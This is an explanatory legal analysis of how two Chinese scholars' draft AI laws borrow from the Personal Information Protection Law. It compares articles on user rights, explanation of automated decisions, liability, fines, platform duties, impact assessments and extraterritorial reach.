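# China's Personal Information Protection Law as a model for scholars' draft AI laws

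## What are the PIPL and the two scholars' drafts?

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's general law on personal data. It sets out when companies and public bodies may collect and use information about people, what those people can ask of them, and which authorities enforce the rules. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November that year.

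Two groups of Chinese scholars have since written draft AI laws that share many of the PIPL's mechanisms. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released the first version of its Model Law in August 2023. Seven authors led from the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) released their own draft in March 2024. Neither draft is law. The NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include AI legislation, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

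### Drafts that bind nobody

A scholars' draft, or "expert suggestion draft", is a complete bill, with chapters and numbered articles, that academics write as a proposal to lawmakers. Sometimes a government office commissions it, and sometimes the academics write it on their own initiative. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, a study of the PIPL's origins, observe that legal scholars play a prominent part in Chinese lawmaking and that their bills often considerably influence the formal process. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, are more guarded, noting that some drafts feed directly into the official text while in other cases the whole effort falters.

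A scholar's draft has no legal force, because only the official procedure makes law. It enters that procedure only if the official drafters choose to use it. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* names the PIPL's two principal drafters as the general office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. The Standing Committee took up the bill in October 2020, April 2021 and August 2021.

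### From the 2005 draft to the 2021 law

The PIPL also had scholarly forerunners, the earliest from CASS. In 2003 the State Council's Informatization Office commissioned a CASS team under the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on personal information protection. Zhou described the commission in *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. The team studied privacy laws in the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada, as Mingli Shi recounts in DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020). The team finished its draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006.

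The project then stalled, for two reasons according to Zhou. A government restructuring in 2008 moved the work from the State Council office to a bureau under a ministry, where it had less impetus. And before 2010, cloud computing and big data were too new to have caused the kind of intrusion that later made a privacy law urgent. Legislators meanwhile addressed personal information piecemeal, through criminal offenses in 2009, a Standing Committee decision in 2012, consumer law in 2013, the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and the Civil Code in 2020. A clause in the AI drafts that resembles the PIPL may therefore come from one of these earlier measures.

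Li and Chen describe a 2017 bill led by the NPC deputy Wu Xiaoling, with clear traces of EU law. In 2019, the scholars Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin published *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, which has 106 articles in nine chapters and the declared objective of providing a reference for legislation. Their draft has separate chapters for "information businesses" and "government departments", while the PIPL has one general set of rules for both, with a short section of special provisions for state organs. Article 4 of the draft gives the national cyberspace authority the job of coordinating the other regulators, in words close to Article 60 of the PIPL. But Li and Chen point out that many of the institutions Zhang and Ge proposed never reached the statute.

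Webster and Zhou find little of the 2005 draft's content in the 2021 law, because technology and the surrounding law had changed so much. Li and Chen see one structural trace: the 2005 text had separate rules for the public and private sectors, and the PIPL also treats the two differently. The trace is faint, because Article 33 of the PIPL applies the whole law to state organs and only four further articles adjust it for them. Li and Chen also judge the PIPL's public-sector rules to be not much different, on paper, from the EU's. A government office had asked for the 2005 draft and a leading institute had written it, yet it had very little influence on the law passed sixteen years later. That is a reason to doubt that the scholars' AI drafts are a preview of China's AI law.

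### What came from the GDPR

The official drafters drew more visibly on a foreign text, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The best evidence is Article 3 of the PIPL, which covers handling personal information abroad if the purpose is to offer products or services to people in China, or if it involves analyzing or assessing what they do. The GDPR applies abroad under the same two conditions. Li and Chen trace these conditions to a 2012 European Commission proposal and find nothing similar in Chinese legislation before the first PIPL draft of 2020, which makes coincidence unlikely.

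They list many other parallels, including a definition of personal information based on an "identified or identifiable" person, an exemption for household use, the right to withdraw consent, data portability, impact assessments and breach notices. The general principles are weaker evidence, since several go back to OECD guidelines of 1980 and a Council of Europe convention of 1981.

The PIPL differs from the GDPR most clearly in who enforces it and how data leave the country. EU law requires independent supervisory authorities, while in China the Cyberspace Administration coordinates enforcement and various ministries and agencies share the work. To send personal data abroad, a Chinese company generally needs a state security assessment, a certification or a standard contract. It also needs the individual's consent, which cannot replace these measures. Li and Chen connect both features to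 national security. Zhou Hanhua had singled out both as distinctively Chinese while the law was still in draft.

### The individual and the handler

The PIPL centers on the personal information handler, which DigiChina's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), defines as any organization or individual that "autonomously decide[s] handling purposes and handling methods" (Article 73). Some translators write "processor", which misleads readers who know EU law, where the equivalent is the "controller". Someone who only works on the handler's instructions is an "entrusted person" (Article 21).

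The law is organized around the relation between this handler and the individual whom the information concerns. After the general provisions, Chapter II sets the conditions for handling. The handler needs one of seven grounds (Article 13), such as consent, a contract, a statutory duty or an emergency, and must tell the individual who is collecting the information, what they are collecting, why, and how long they will keep it (Article 17). Chapter III adds rules for sending data abroad. Chapter IV lets the individual ask for access, correction or deletion and go to court if the handler refuses. Chapter V requires the handler to take security measures, conduct audits and assess the impact of risky uses beforehand. The last three chapters deal with regulators, liability and definitions. All of these rules presuppose an identifiable person and somebody who decided what to do with that person's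 information.

### The CASS Model Law and the CUPL-led draft

After the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, the CASS team quickly responded with version 1.0 of its draft, released on 16 August 2023 according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)"*. Webster and Zhou report that the team's leader, Zhou Hui, is deputy head of the academy's research office for cyber and information law and chairs a project on the ethics and regulation of AI. An explanatory note presented the draft as a reference for legislative work, with a revision to follow. The full text is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a guest translation organized by Concordia AI. The draft's main regulatory tool is a "negative list" of AI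 products and services that need a government permit.

Later versions came at uneven intervals:

- **1.1**, 7 September 2023. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a law firm's notice, describes it as an update of the August text.
- **2.0**, 16 April 2024. CASS and the Internet Society of China presented it at a conference with several universities. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports new detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, including provisions on training data and on personal information in research and development. The negative list stayed, as the summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) confirms.
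- **3.0**, 28 June 2025. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, list thirty drafters and announce a liability "safe harbor" for generative AI, whistleblower protections and clauses on end-user rights.

With that much revision, a gap in version 1.0 need not be a gap in version 3.0.

The CUPL-led draft exists in a single published version of 96 articles in nine chapters. It appeared on 16 March 2024 on the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. The English translation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, names all seven authors:

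- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

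Six of them are professors of various ranks, and Cheng is a senior engineer. The draft's heaviest duties apply only to a class it calls "critical AI".

Set side by side, the chapter plans look like this:

| Subject | PIPL (74 articles) | CASS Model Law 1.0 (73 articles) | CUPL-led draft (96 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General provisions | I | 1 | I |
| Promotion of the industry | none | 2 | II |
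| Conditions for the regulated activity | II (handling rules), III (transfers abroad) | 3 (permits and filing) | no separate chapter |
| Rights | IV (individuals) | no separate chapter | III (users) |
| Duties | V (handlers) | 4 (developers, providers) | IV (developers, providers) |
| Regulators and supervision | VI | 5 | V |
| Special uses of AI | none | none | VI |
| International cooperation | no separate chapter | no separate chapter | VII |
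| Legal liability | VII | 6 | VIII |
| Supplementary provisions | VIII | 7 | IX |

The PIPL and the two AI drafts all put general provisions at the front and liability and definitions at the back. This is very weak evidence that the drafts followed the PIPL, because Zhang and Ge used the same structure in 2019 and it is ordinary in Chinese statutes. The rights chapter is stronger evidence. The PIPL and the CUPL-led draft both have one directly before the chapter on duties, whereas Model Law 1.0 puts a right to an explanation among the duties of providers (Article 36). The chapters on industrial policy are evidence against the PIPL as a model, since both AI drafts devote their second chapter to computing power, data and talent, and the PIPL has no such chapter.

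### Developer, provider, user

Both AI drafts have three roles in place of the PIPL's handler: developer, provider and user. Under Article 71 of Model Law 1.0, a developer does only research and development work, such as designing algorithms, labeling data or training models. A provider offers AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public. Because of the word "only", a company that trains a model and also sells access to it seems to count as a provider. A user uses AI in accordance with its nature and purposes. Article 94 of the CUPL-led draft defines the roles almost circularly, as those who develop, provide and use AI products and services.

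The PIPL assigns responsibility based on who decides how personal information is handled, while the AI drafts assign it based on what someone does in bringing AI from the laboratory to the customer. The drafts' approach is more likely related to the EU AI Act, which has a similar typology, as noted by Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer contributing to Webster and Zhou's forum.

The person on the other side also differs between the PIPL and the drafts. In the PIPL, it is always the individual whom the information describes. The user of an AI system, however, may be a bank that scores loan applicants. The affected person is then the applicant, who is not the system's developer, provider or user.

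### How to tell borrowing from coincidence

Neither draft names the PIPL, although the CUPL-led draft refers to the Copyright Law and the Patent Law (Article 36). No member of either team is known to have described the PIPL as a template. The closest statement is in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors all helped draft version 3.0 of the Model Law. They describe strict data protection as part of how China already regulates self-driving cars and financial AI, without saying what the Model Law was based on. In the joint essays *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the opening discussion of safety refers to AI laws and documents from UNESCO, the EU, the United States and Japan.

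The evidence that the drafts borrowed from the PIPL is therefore their wording, and the strongest matches are nearly verbatim and distinctive. For example, Article 58 of the PIPL requires large internet platforms to set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and to publish social responsibility reports. Article 43 of Model Law 1.0 would require developers of foundation models, the broadly trained models that others adapt to many tasks, to do both. Two drafting teams would be very unlikely to choose this combination independently.

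More often, the drafts use the same mechanism as the PIPL but with different details. The PIPL requires regular compliance audits (Article 54), while Model Law 1.0 requires an audit at least every two years and extends it to algorithms and outputs (Article 46). The PIPL is a plausible source for this requirement, but audits are common enough that it could have come from elsewhere.

Stock clauses are weak evidence that the scholars' drafts borrowed from the PIPL. For example, all three texts allow China to respond to discriminatory foreign measures with similar measures of its own (PIPL Article 43, Model Law 1.0 Article 60, CUPL-led draft Article 79). The 2020 draft of the Data Security Law did too, as Shi noted at the time, so a drafter could have copied the clause from that draft or from the PIPL.

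Article 24 of the PIPL and Article 36 of Model Law 1.0 use the same Chinese phrase, 对个人权益有重大影响, for a serious effect on a person's rights and interests. The match is easy to miss in English because one translation uses "major influence" and the other "large impact".

A clause that really does match the PIPL may still have come from another text. The CUPL-led draft appeared seven months after Model Law 1.0, and six of its seven authors joined Zhou Hui in the 2024 essays, so its PIPL-like clauses may have come through the CASS text. Where the PIPL follows the GDPR, the scholars could have borrowed directly from the GDPR.

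## Which user rights and remedies follow the PIPL?

The CUPL-led draft comes closest to the PIPL in its chapter on rights. Chapter IV of the PIPL (Articles 44 to 50) sets out what individuals can ask of a personal information handler. Chapter III of the draft (Articles 32 to 40) sets out what people can ask of AI developers and providers. Four of the draft's nine articles have a counterpart in the PIPL:

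| Right | PIPL | CUPL-led draft | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know | 17, 44 | 33 | Covers how the AI works, its limits and its risks |
| To look up, copy, correct and delete | 45–47 | 34 | Binds developers and providers |
| To an explanation and to refuse | 24 | 35 | Adds a new decision with human participation; includes organizations |
| To complain and sue | 50 | 40 | Allows lawsuits over late answers; includes organizations |

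The other five articles deal with equal treatment, ownership of AI-generated content, workers, "digitally disadvantaged groups" such as the elderly, and help and training.

The drafters do not credit the PIPL for the chapter. In the joint essays by Yang and colleagues, Zhang Linghan justifies it by the principle that innovation should not come at the expense of individual rights, and links it to the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in October 2023. In *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* (2025), an article on the legal position of AI users, Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, defends a chapter on users partly because it would show the world that China's approach puts people first. But the team did look to the PIPL for at least one other clause, the exemption for personal and household use of AI, for which Han Xuzhi's contribution to the joint essays cites Article 72 of the PIPL and the EU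 AI Act as precedents.

### The right to know and rights over personal data

Article 44 of the PIPL gives individuals a right to know about the handling of their information, and Article 17 lists what the handler must tell them. In the English text of the *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the list includes the handler's name and contact details, how individuals can exercise their rights, and anything else that laws and regulations require.

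Article 33 of the CUPL-led draft uses the same Chinese term for the right, 知情权. Its list begins and ends the same way, but the items in between cover the AI's functions, purpose, operating mechanisms, limitations, risks, and any license or filing.

Much of that content has a closer source than the PIPL. Article 35 of Model Law 1.0 already required providers to disclose a product's purpose, main operating mechanism, permit or filing, and the user's rights and remedies. Article 16 of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms has similar wording on purpose and mechanism. The name of the right and the contact details may come from the PIPL, but the rest probably does not.

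One sentence in Article 34 of the draft requires developers and providers to deal promptly with requests to look up, copy, correct, supplement or delete personal information. These rights come from Articles 45 to 47 of the PIPL, but the sentence closely follows Article 11 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, and its wording seems to have come from there. Article 11 also bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping or sharing users' inputs and usage records, and the draft repeats these prohibitions.

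The short version leaves out people's right to move their information to another handler (PIPL Article 45), the list of situations that require deletion (Article 47) and certain rights for close relatives after a person's death (Article 49). These omissions matter little as long as the PIPL stays in force beside an AI law.

Another sentence in Article 34 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues does point to the PIPL itself. It forbids developers and providers to use AI to analyze or evaluate someone's behavior, interests, or economic, health or credit status without the individual's consent or another legal basis. Article 73 of the PIPL lists the same five things in the same order, but as part of its definition of automated decision-making, which is using a computer program to analyze and evaluate them and then making a decision. The draft turns this definition into a prohibition and drops the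 requirement of a decision, so profiling alone triggers the rule.

Article 40 follows the procedure in Article 50 of the PIPL. The company must set up a channel for requests and give reasons if it refuses one, and the person who made the request can then sue. The draft adds a right to sue if the company fails to deal with the request in time.

### What became of PIPL Article 24

Article 24 of the PIPL regulates automated decision-making, and parts of it reappear throughout the two AI drafts. It begins by prohibiting "unreasonable differential treatment" of individuals in prices and other terms of a transaction. Both drafts make this a general principle that is not limited to transactions (Model Law 1.0 Article 8, CUPL-led draft Article 5). The CUPL-led draft also applies it to self-driving cars, which must not discriminate unreasonably among other road users when the vehicle is in danger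 (Article 75).

Article 24 also requires companies that send personalized marketing to offer a version without personalization or an easy way to refuse. Article 35 of the CUPL-led draft goes much further and would let users refuse AI altogether unless it is part of a product's basic functions. This exception resembles the one in Article 16 of the PIPL, which lets a company refuse service to someone who withholds consent only if the company needs the information to provide the service.

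The last paragraph of Article 24 of the PIPL is the most important for individuals. If an automated decision significantly affects their rights and interests, they can ask the handler to explain it, and they can refuse a decision made only by automated means. (The NPC's English version has "clarification" where the translation from China Briefing, a business publication, has "explanation".) Article 35 of the CUPL-led draft keeps both rights and adds a right to have the provider redo the decision with human participation.

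The addition fills a gap in Article 24, which does not specify what the handler must do after a refusal. The idea may not have originated in China, however, since Article 22 of the GDPR already includes a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions.

The draft also gives these rights to organizations, which the PIPL cannot do because personal information by definition relates to a natural person. If a bank used AI to reject a small company's loan application, the company could demand an explanation under Article 35 of the draft but not under Article 24 of the PIPL.

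### The explanation right in the CASS Model Law

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) has no chapter on rights and puts its right to an explanation among the duties of developers and providers (Article 36). If an AI product greatly affects individuals' rights and interests, users can ask the provider to explain how the product reaches decisions, and can complain if the explanation is unreasonable. The provider's response may take account of the risk, the setting and the state of the technology. Article 36 is more specific than Article 24 of the PIPL about the content of the explanation, but gives users no right to refuse the decision.

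A few other provisions give people some of the protection a rights chapter would. A provider that shuts down a service must delete users' personal information within 30 working days (Article 48), which puts a deadline on a duty already in Article 47 of the PIPL. Anyone can report to the regulator unlawful activity involving AI on the negative list (Article 31) or ask the regulator to clear up doubts about such AI (Article 32). Articles 31 and 32 give people claims on the state rather than on the handler, as the PIPL's rights chapter does.

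Version 2.0 did not add a rights chapter. Zhou Hui, the team's leader, explained in the essays by Yang and colleagues that the draft covers principles, development, the management system, duties of developers and providers, governance, and liability. Explainability remained one of the duties. Zhou also suggested that the chapter on development could reduce companies' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models, which would weaken the PIPL's protection in that area.

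Version 3.0 partly addressed user rights with the clauses that Zhou and colleagues announced. The team released it in Chinese on 29 March 2025, according to the journalist Yang Xingfang in *智能向善的新解法* (2025). The multilingual edition is dated three months later.

The new clauses may still leave out people who are affected by AI but do not use it. Version 3.0 has the same definition of "user" as version 1.0, which covers only those who use AI. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong quote the version 3.0 definition in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), an article on the duties of generative AI users.

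### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer buys recruitment software from an AI provider. The software scores an applicant's résumé and rejects it, and nobody at the employer looks at the case. The three texts give different answers to who can demand an explanation, and from whom:

| Text | Who can ask | Whom they can ask |
|---|---|---|
| PIPL, Article 24 | The applicant | The employer, as handler |
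| Model Law 1.0, Article 36 | The employer, as user | The provider |
| CUPL-led draft, Article 35 | The applicant, as an affected person | The provider |

Under the PIPL, the employer is the handler because it decides why and how to process the résumé, so the applicant can ask it for an explanation and refuse a purely automated decision. The provider is an entrusted party if it only follows the employer's instructions, and must help the employer meet its obligations (Article 59). If the two jointly decide how to use the résumés, the applicant can exercise these rights against either (Article 20).

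Under Model Law 1.0, the user is most naturally the employer. An applicant who answers a recruitment chatbot's questions is arguably using the AI too, but Article 66 counts against this reading. It provides for the losses of "the user or affected individuals or organizations", so the drafters knew the difference and mentioned only users in Article 36. Oddly, the right depends on a large impact on individuals, but the applicant who suffers that impact probably cannot exercise it.

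The arrangement makes more sense alongside the PIPL. The applicant asks the employer for an explanation under Article 24 of the PIPL. The employer, which may not know how the software works, asks the provider under Article 36 of the Model Law, and the developer must cooperate. Liu and Ma support the first step, arguing that users of generative AI who process personal information owe explanations to the people concerned.

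Article 35 of the CUPL-led draft covers any individual whose rights and interests an AI product may significantly affect, including the applicant, whether or not that person uses the product. Its right to an explanation does not require a fully automated decision, so it would still apply if a recruiter approved the software's rejection. In that case, the employer could argue under the PIPL that Article 24 did not apply because a human had made the decision.

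Article 35 sends the applicant to the wrong company. The provider can explain its software and have a person score the résumé again, but only the employer can reconsider the rejection. If the employer built the software for its own use, there may be no provider. Article 37 of the draft bars employers from punishing or dismissing workers based solely on AI, but it does not mention applicants.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, people affected by certain high-risk systems can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organization that uses the system to make the decision. In the example this is the employer, as under the PIPL. The CUPL-led draft may have taken the idea of protecting affected people from the EU's work on the AI Act, but it did not follow the EU on who has to answer them.

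### Who has to prove fault?

Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a handler that infringes someone's rights over personal information and causes harm is liable for damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This reverses the usual burden of proof on fault, but the claimant would still have to prove the infringement and the harm. The amount depends on the individual's losses or the handler's gains or, if these are hard to establish, on the circumstances.

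Article 66 of Model Law 1.0 has the same two parts in the same order, the reversed burden of proof and then the formula for damages. But it makes developers and providers liable only if they have also breached their duties under the law. The applicant would apparently have to show a breach of duty before the burden shifted. The employer is only a user, so Article 66 does not cover it.

The CUPL-led draft reverses the burden of proof only for critical AI (Article 85). For other AI, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations, and the draft leaves the injured person to prove this. Critical AI includes systems with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity. The applicant could argue that recruitment software affects dignity, but the definition does not mention employment. The employer is liable if it is at fault (Article 86), and the draft does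 not reverse the burden here either. An applicant complaining about how the résumé was handled would therefore often do better to sue the employer under the PIPL.

Both parts of the PIPL's rule have counterparts in the Civil Code. Article 1165 allows statutes to presume fault, and Article 1182 has a similar formula for damages. These are standard elements of Chinese tort law, but Article 66 of Model Law 1.0 combines them as the PIPL does, which makes the PIPL a likely direct source.

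### Public-interest lawsuits

The provisions on public-interest lawsuits match more closely. Article 70 of the PIPL applies when a handler breaks the law and infringes the rights of many individuals. It allows three kinds of plaintiff:

- the procuratorates, China's public prosecutors
- consumer organizations specified by law
- organizations designated by the cyberspace authority

Article 67 of Model Law 1.0 and Article 92 of the CUPL-led draft have the same trigger as the PIPL's public-interest litigation clause and list the same plaintiffs in the same order, except that the AI regulator replaces the cyberspace authority. China's Civil Procedure Law has provided for public-interest litigation since 2012, so including it does not by itself point to the PIPL. But the shared details are specific enough to suggest that the drafters adapted the PIPL's clause.

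Both drafts are also narrower than the PIPL, because they allow these lawsuits over the provision of AI and do not mention its use. If an employer misused well-made software to reject thousands of applicants, a procuratorate could sue it under the PIPL for mishandling their information, but apparently not under either AI draft. The clauses also cover only individuals' rights, even though the CUPL-led draft gives organizations a right to an explanation.

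### Fines

The fines are the clearest textual match among the remedies. In all three texts, the regulator begins with an order to correct the violation, a warning and confiscation of illegal income, and can fine a company that refuses to comply up to RMB 1 million. The managers and staff directly responsible face fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. In serious cases, the range for them rises to between RMB 100,000 and 1 million, and the company faces much larger penalties:

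| | PIPL, Article 66 | Model Law 1.0, Article 61 | CUPL-led draft, Article 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum company fine | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover | RMB 50 million or 4% | RMB 50 million or 5% |
| Turnover-based ceiling for a firm with RMB 2 billion turnover | RMB 100 million | RMB 80 million | RMB 100 million |

The turnover-based ceiling exceeds the fixed one when a firm's turnover is above RMB 1 billion (at a 5% rate) or RMB 1.25 billion (at 4%). None of the three texts specifies whether this means worldwide turnover or only turnover in China.

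The penalty amounts are stronger evidence that the drafts follow the PIPL than the escalating series of penalties, which is ordinary in Chinese regulatory law. The CUPL-led draft repeats every figure in Article 66 of the PIPL and the power to temporarily ban responsible individuals from senior posts. Model Law 1.0 omits the ban and changes only one figure, setting the share of turnover at 4%. That is also the highest percentage in the GDPR, although no drafter is known to have given this as the reason for the change.

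The CUPL-led draft would apply these fines to users as well as developers and providers, so the employer in the example could be fined under Article 82. The general fines in Model Law 1.0 cover only developing and providing AI.

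## Which company duties, assessments and foreign-reach rules follow the PIPL?

The most distinctive match between the PIPL and either AI draft is a set of duties for powerful companies. Article 58 of the PIPL covers important internet platforms with a huge number of users and complex businesses. Article 43 of Model Law 1.0 would place similar duties on developers of foundation models:

| Duty | PIPL, Article 58 | Model Law 1.0, Article 43 |
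|---|---|---|
| Outside supervision | An independent body, mainly of outsiders, supervises the protection of personal information | An independent body, mainly of outsiders, supervises the model's development |
| Fair rules | Open, fair and impartial platform rules set out the duties of businesses on the platform | Open, fair and impartial rules of use set out the duties of those who build on or provide the model |
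| Cutting off violators | The platform stops serving businesses that seriously break the law on personal information | The developer takes measures, such as stopping service, against those who seriously violate the AI law |
| Public reports | Regular social responsibility reports on personal information | A social responsibility report every year |

Both texts use the same Chinese phrase for setting up the supervisory body, 成立主要由外部成员组成的独立机构. The rule was also new to Chinese statutes when the PIPL introduced it. In IFLR's 2021 *Primer* on the second draft of the PIPL, Annie Xue of Gen Law Firm called the platform article "an innovation at the law level" and traced it to US experience. The CASS team therefore very probably took these duties from the PIPL.

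Model Law 1.0 changes who has to comply. The PIPL's duties depend on a platform's importance, size and complexity, but Article 43 of the model law sets no threshold for developers of foundation models, a term the law does not define. A university laboratory that trained a small foundation model would apparently need a supervisory body and an annual report. Article 43 also replaces the PIPL's compliance system for personal information with systems for managing security risks, models and data, and it forbids developers to abuse a dominant market position.

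In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), an article on foundation model safety, the team's leader, Zhou Hui, treats foundation model companies as platforms. Zhou quotes a description of them as "gatekeepers" of the digital technology market and argues that every application inherits the flaws of the model it is built on. This may explain why the team turned to a rule for internet platforms. But Zhou warns that outside experts and supervisory committees may lack the power and resources to influence a company's decisions. Neither Article 58 nor Article 43 gives the supervisory body any specific powers.

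Version 2.0 kept at least part of Article 43. According to Zhou Hui, it requires foundation model developers to have the three management systems, devote enough resources to safety and deal with violations by those who build on their models.

The CUPL-led draft has no counterpart to the PIPL's Article 58 and deals with foundation models mainly through liability. Its Article 90 also requires the developer to sign a contract with anyone who builds on the model, covering permitted uses and the handling of risks. This requirement partly serves the same purpose as platform rules. The draft's Article 46 requires providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, but its wording closely follows Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI.

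### Incidents, audits and the person in charge

Under Article 57 of the PIPL, a handler that discovers a leak, alteration or loss of personal information must act at once and notify the regulator and the individuals concerned. The notice has three parts:

- what happened and what harm it could cause
- what the handler has done and what individuals can do to limit the harm
- how to contact the handler

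Under the PIPL, a handler need not notify individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, although the regulator can still order it to. Article 34 of Model Law 1.0 requires a similar three-part notice, with the same exception and power for the regulator. The GDPR has a similar exception but divides the notice into four parts, so the PIPL is the more likely source.

The CASS team then extended the duty along the supply chain. The provider must also inform the developer, who has to investigate. If the problem arose during development, the developer must alert other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. The PIPL has no such recall duty. The provider must notify users but not other people affected by the product. If recruitment software malfunctioned, the employer would receive a notice under the Model Law but the applicants would not.

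The CUPL-led draft follows the PIPL's Article 57 less closely. It requires companies to report major incidents to the regulator and leaves the procedure to later rules (Article 43). Only developers and providers of critical AI have a general duty to disclose security risks to users (Article 55).

The Model Law's audit every two years may come from rules for implementing the PIPL. On 3 August 2023, less than two weeks before version 1.0 appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules requiring audits at least every two years for handlers of up to one million people's information. Article 64 of the PIPL lets the regulator summon a company for a talk, or make it hire a professional institution to conduct an audit, if there is a high risk or a security incident. Article 54 of Model Law 1.0 gives the regulator the same powers in the same circumstances, and also lets it demand an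 explanation of how the company protects fairness and safety.

The evidence that internal management duties follow the PIPL is weaker. Article 51 of the PIPL and Article 47 of Model Law 1.0 both require internal rules, staff training and technical safeguards, but so did the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The Model Law's requirements for automatic logs and robustness are closer to the EU AI Act. Article 41 of the CUPL-led draft ties security measures to the size and probability of the risk, the state of technology and the cost. Article 32 of the GDPR lists similar factors, including cost, which Article 51 of the PIPL does not mention.

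The CUPL-led draft closely follows the PIPL's rule on appointing a person in charge. Article 52 of the PIPL requires handlers of more than a certain amount of personal information to appoint someone to supervise their handling activities and protective measures. They must publish this person's contact details and give them, along with the person's name, to the regulator. Article 52 of the draft places the same duties on developers and providers of critical AI.

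The job title also seems to be taken from the PIPL, with "AI" replacing "personal information". The draft by Zhang and colleagues makes this person responsible for "AI protection". "Protection" suits the PIPL, where the equivalent person is responsible for protecting personal information, but the AI draft is mainly concerned with protecting people from AI. Its own Article 82 refers instead to people responsible for "AI security".

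### Impact assessments

The PIPL's impact assessment has three steps. First, the handler checks whether its plans are on the list in Article 55:

- handling sensitive personal information
- automated decision-making
- entrusting information to someone else, sharing it or publishing it
- sending it abroad
- any other handling with a major effect on individuals

If so, the handler must answer the questions in Article 56 before it begins, then keep the report and a record of the handling for at least three years.

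Article 42 of the CUPL-led draft requires a "security risk assessment" with some of the same questions:

| Question | PIPL, Article 56 | CUPL-led draft, Article 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the purpose and method lawful, legitimate and necessary? | Yes | No |
| What are the effects on individuals and the security risks? | Yes | Yes, along with effects on the public interest |
| Are the safeguards lawful, effective and in proportion to the risk? | Yes | Yes |
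| Is there potential bias or discrimination? | No | Yes |
| Has an ethics review taken place where the law requires one? | No | Yes |

Under the PIPL, a handler first has to justify what it wants to do with personal information. An AI company would only have to examine its product's effects and safeguards under the scholars' draft rules, without having to show that the product was necessary.

The draft also requires an assessment before a company provides any AI product or service, and another after significant changes. A company selling software that predicts machine breakdowns would need one even if the software used no personal information. An employer that only used recruitment software would not need one under the draft, because Article 42 applies only to developers and providers, but it would under the PIPL because it was using automated decision-making.

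Neither AI draft adopts the PIPL's triggers for an assessment, such as sensitive information and transfers abroad. Yan Luo, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, told IFLR that these triggers differed from those in the GDPR. Their presence in the drafts would therefore have been the best evidence of borrowing from the PIPL.

The record-keeping rules probably come from the PIPL, because the two texts share questions, a three-year retention period and the word "handling". Article 42 of the AI draft requires companies to "record the handling circumstances" and keep this record and the report for at least three years. In the PIPL, "handling" means processing personal information, but the AI draft doesn't make clear what the company is handling, unless the drafters meant its response to the risks.

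Companies must carry out a further assessment of critical AI at least once a year, either themselves or through an outside organization, fix any problems and report to the regulator (Article 54). The PIPL has no such annual requirement. Article 54's wording closely follows Article 17 of China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems on which sectors such as energy, finance and transport depend.

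Article 38 of Model Law 1.0 has less in common with the PIPL. Providers must identify, assess and control risks before launch and during use, and developers must do so during design, training and testing. The article has the same three-year minimum for keeping records as the PIPL, but no list of questions to answer. Its system for managing risk throughout a product's life is closer to Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Articles 39 and 40 add security assessments and ethics reviews but leave the details to other national rules.

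### Reach beyond China

The PIPL applies abroad mainly when a handler serves people in China or analyzes their behavior. Article 2 of each AI draft instead covers developing, providing or using AI abroad if this may affect China's national security, its public interests, or the lawful rights and interests of individuals or organizations.

The closest model is Article 2 of the Data Security Law, adopted in June 2021, which protects the same interests as the AI drafts, in the same order. But that article requires actual harm, and then allows China to pursue legal liability. Under the AI drafts, a possible effect is enough to make the whole law apply. The drafts seem to take their protected interests from the Data Security Law and lower the threshold.

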